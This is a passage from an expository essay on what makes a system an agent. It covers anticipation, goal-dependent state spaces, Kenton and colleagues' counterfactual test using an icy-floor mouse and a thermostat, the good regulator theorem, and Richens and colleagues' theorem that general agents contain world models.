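Search is one way for a system to take account of the future. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson consider anticipation more generally. They require it for agency but not for goal-directedness, which they tie to self-maintenance. A goal-directed organism becomes an agent when its own organisation also lets it adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. They think returning to a preferred state is too weak a test of agency, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all show stable or recurrent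 behaviour.

The cat acts before any mouse comes out, while a thermostat responds only once the room is cold. A timer that turns the heating on at five o'clock also acts before the evening chill, but it doesn't meet López-Díaz and Gershenson's requirement that the anticipation come from within the system, because the person who set it did the anticipating.

Anticipation doesn't obviously require a representation of the goal. A tree that drops its leaves as the days get shorter is preparing for frost, but it needs only a mechanism that responds to the shortening days, a present cue that has reliably come before frost in the past. The tree doesn't have to compare a winter with leaves to a winter without them.

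López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve the term *open-endedness* for organisms that can rebuild the variables and standards by which they stay viable. Nobody could write down a permanent state space for such an organism in advance.

### States that depend on the goal

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that even a single, unchanging goal has to come before the state space, because an agent's goal determines which situations count as different. Someone crossing a busy road needs to distinguish a red signal from a green one, whereas someone hailing a taxi needs to distinguish free taxis from occupied ones.

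Their construction starts with experiences, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. A goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions on experiences. Distributions that are equally good for the goal form one *telic state*. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, write the resulting state space as

S_g = Δ(H)/∼_g,

where H is the set of experiences, Δ(H) is the set of probability distributions on H, and ∼_g means "equally good for goal g".

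Suppose someone can walk to the park by four routes, two of which pass a café. If they only want to reach the park, all four routes belong to one state. If they also want coffee, the routes form two states. A person who tosses a coin to choose between the two kinds of route gets coffee half the time, which is a third state. If only the chance of coffee matters, there is one state for every probability from 0 to 1.

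This construction also gives a distance between a policy and a goal. The coin-tosser is 0.53 bits away from the goal of getting coffee on 90% of walks, so the chance of reaching that rate by luck over N walks shrinks roughly as 2 to the power −0.53N. Learning means changing the policy to reduce that distance.

Amir, Niv and Langdon applied the idea to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water. They scored each rat's history by a weighted sum of three differences: large servings minus small ones, short delays minus long ones, and right-hand choices minus left-hand ones. If serving size and delay have equal weights, swapping a small serving for a large one changes the score by the same amount as swapping a long delay for a short one, so two histories of equal length that differ only in this way belong to the same state. They found the weights that best fitted each rat. The weights on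 large servings and short delays were significantly higher than for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on side was not. These results show what the rats preferred among three features the researchers had picked, but not that the rats failed to distinguish histories with the same score.

In the general definition, X and U are separate, and many states can have the same value. Telic states can't tie, because the same ordering defines both the states and their ranking. This makes them awkward to use for prediction. If the goal is 20 degrees, a room at 18 and a room at 22 are equally good. On a 5-degree day, the simple thermostat takes the 18-degree room to 19.4 and the 22-degree room to 18.6, which are not equally good. A state that merged the two rooms would have no single successor, so there would be no map f.

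Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon can reply that a physicist's variables also serve a goal, which is to predict and control a system. But an observer who wants to predict an animal can choose a detailed state space first and then group the states according to the animal's goal. Amir and colleagues' own construction is similar, since it starts from a fixed set of observations and actions. They concede that this "shifts the burden" to explaining those observations and actions, and suggest that goals may shape perception and action too. Their argument is more convincing as an account of what the animal distinguishes than as a reason why an observer can't fix X.

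### What if the action had a different effect?

Kenton and colleagues test whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This test, which the rock in the pipe failed, doesn't require finding a representation of the goal.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The experimenter then changes p and q and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change, for instance through repeated trials.

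| p | q | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese should go left if only one of the two numbers changes and stay on the right if both do. A mouse that always goes right does as well as possible in the first row but fails the test.

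The experimenter can also test whether the mouse's position is an end or only a means. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants cheese stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. A similar experiment could help with Scheffler's cat. If mice start using another hole and the cat learns to wait there, but it ignores changes in where its owner puts the cream, then it was waiting for mice. This holds even if the hole was empty that day, because the evidence comes from other days.

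An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler that removes 4 degrees per step, the thermostat still turns it on below 20 degrees. On a 10-degree day, a room at 16 degrees then drops to 10.8, then 6.64, and eventually approaches −10. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with its designers passes, since the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy, because the policy no longer changes.

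They consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But including the creator makes the test very easy to pass. Even a bowl made to hold a marble would pass, because its maker would have shaped it differently if marbles rolled uphill.

The thermostat that searches also fails if its predictions are built in, because it keeps predicting that the unit will warm the room. It passes if it revises its predictions from experience. A thermostat with no search could also pass if it had an extra rule to swap "on" and "off" when the room keeps getting colder after the unit comes on. Internal search is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for passing.

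A lookup table with one action for each temperature fails the test, even if its entries are the best possible for the original heater. A table with an entry for every history of readings could pass, because it could include an instruction to stop using the unit after a series of falling temperatures. It would then respond to the change just as a learner does. With 41 possible readings, such a table needs about 10¹⁶ entries to cover just ten steps. Whether it adapts its policy or follows a fixed one is a matter of definition, as Abel and colleagues found with adaptation in general. The test detects sensitivity to consequences, whatever mechanism produces it.

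The result depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. If the model contains the mouse's position but not the cheese, the result is that position is the goal. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in a model that includes variables for how each part works, but not in essentially the same model without them. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure, MEG, uses ordinary causal models instead.

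### What success implies about the inside

Perhaps any sufficiently successful system must have a certain inner structure. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, usually summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. A regulator responds to the states of a system, and counts as good if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. Choosing at random between responses to a state never makes outcomes more predictable than the best fixed response does, so the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to responses a model.

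*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the fixed response could be the same for every state. The constantly heated room is an example. If every day is 10 degrees outside, that room stays at 30 degrees and its entropy is zero. The room with a thermostat alternates between two temperatures, so its entropy is 1 bit. By the theorem's standard, a controller that never touches the switch is the better regulator, and its single response counts as a model of the room. The theorem doesn't prove that a regulator can predict anything or that it represents a goal.

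Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They make these assumptions.

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Action a takes state s to state s′ with a fixed probability P_ss′(a), which depends on nothing earlier. Some finite sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the whole state. Its policy gives a definite action for each history and each goal that someone sets it.
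- A basic goal is to bring about one of a given set of state–action pairs now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of basic goals, or several alternative sequences, any of which will do. Its depth is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.
- For every composite goal of depth n or less, where n is greater than 1, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve.

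The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂_ss′(a) of every transition probability, and the error is at most

√( 2P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Richens and colleagues call such a set of estimates a *world model*. The table shows the largest possible error for a transition with probability 0.75, such as moving in the chosen direction on the ice.

| Depth n | Share of the best possible success rate, 1 − δ | Largest error |
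|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

An agent that does quite badly at very long tasks must therefore encode the probabilities as accurately as one that does well at shorter tasks. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound under the second row's conditions is about 0.005, so the agent may encode almost nothing about that transition.

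The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices when it pursues either-or goals. Suppose the mouse must try going right from the same square 100 times, and it can choose to succeed either by slipping at most k times or by slipping more than k times. With a one-in-four chance of slipping, a perfect agent chooses "at most k" when k is 25 or more, and "more than k" when k is lower. Its choices switch at 25, so an observer can estimate the probability as 25 in 100. The agent never has to state a probability, and it has to be competent only at a small set of goals like these.

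The result doesn't extend to agents that are competent only at achieving immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next step whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its policy. A thermostat that plans at most one step ahead therefore need not contain a world model.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

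The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so it would contain a world model even though it never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments takes more than this. Richens and Everitt had shown earlier that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Passing Kenton and colleagues' test in one or two cases implies much less about what an agent has learned.

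Neither result shows that a system must represent a goal of its own. In the world-model theorem, somebody else supplies the goal as an instruction, and the policy encodes how the surroundings work. The theorem also doesn't cover Scheffler's cat, because the cat can't see behind the wall and doesn't take instructions.
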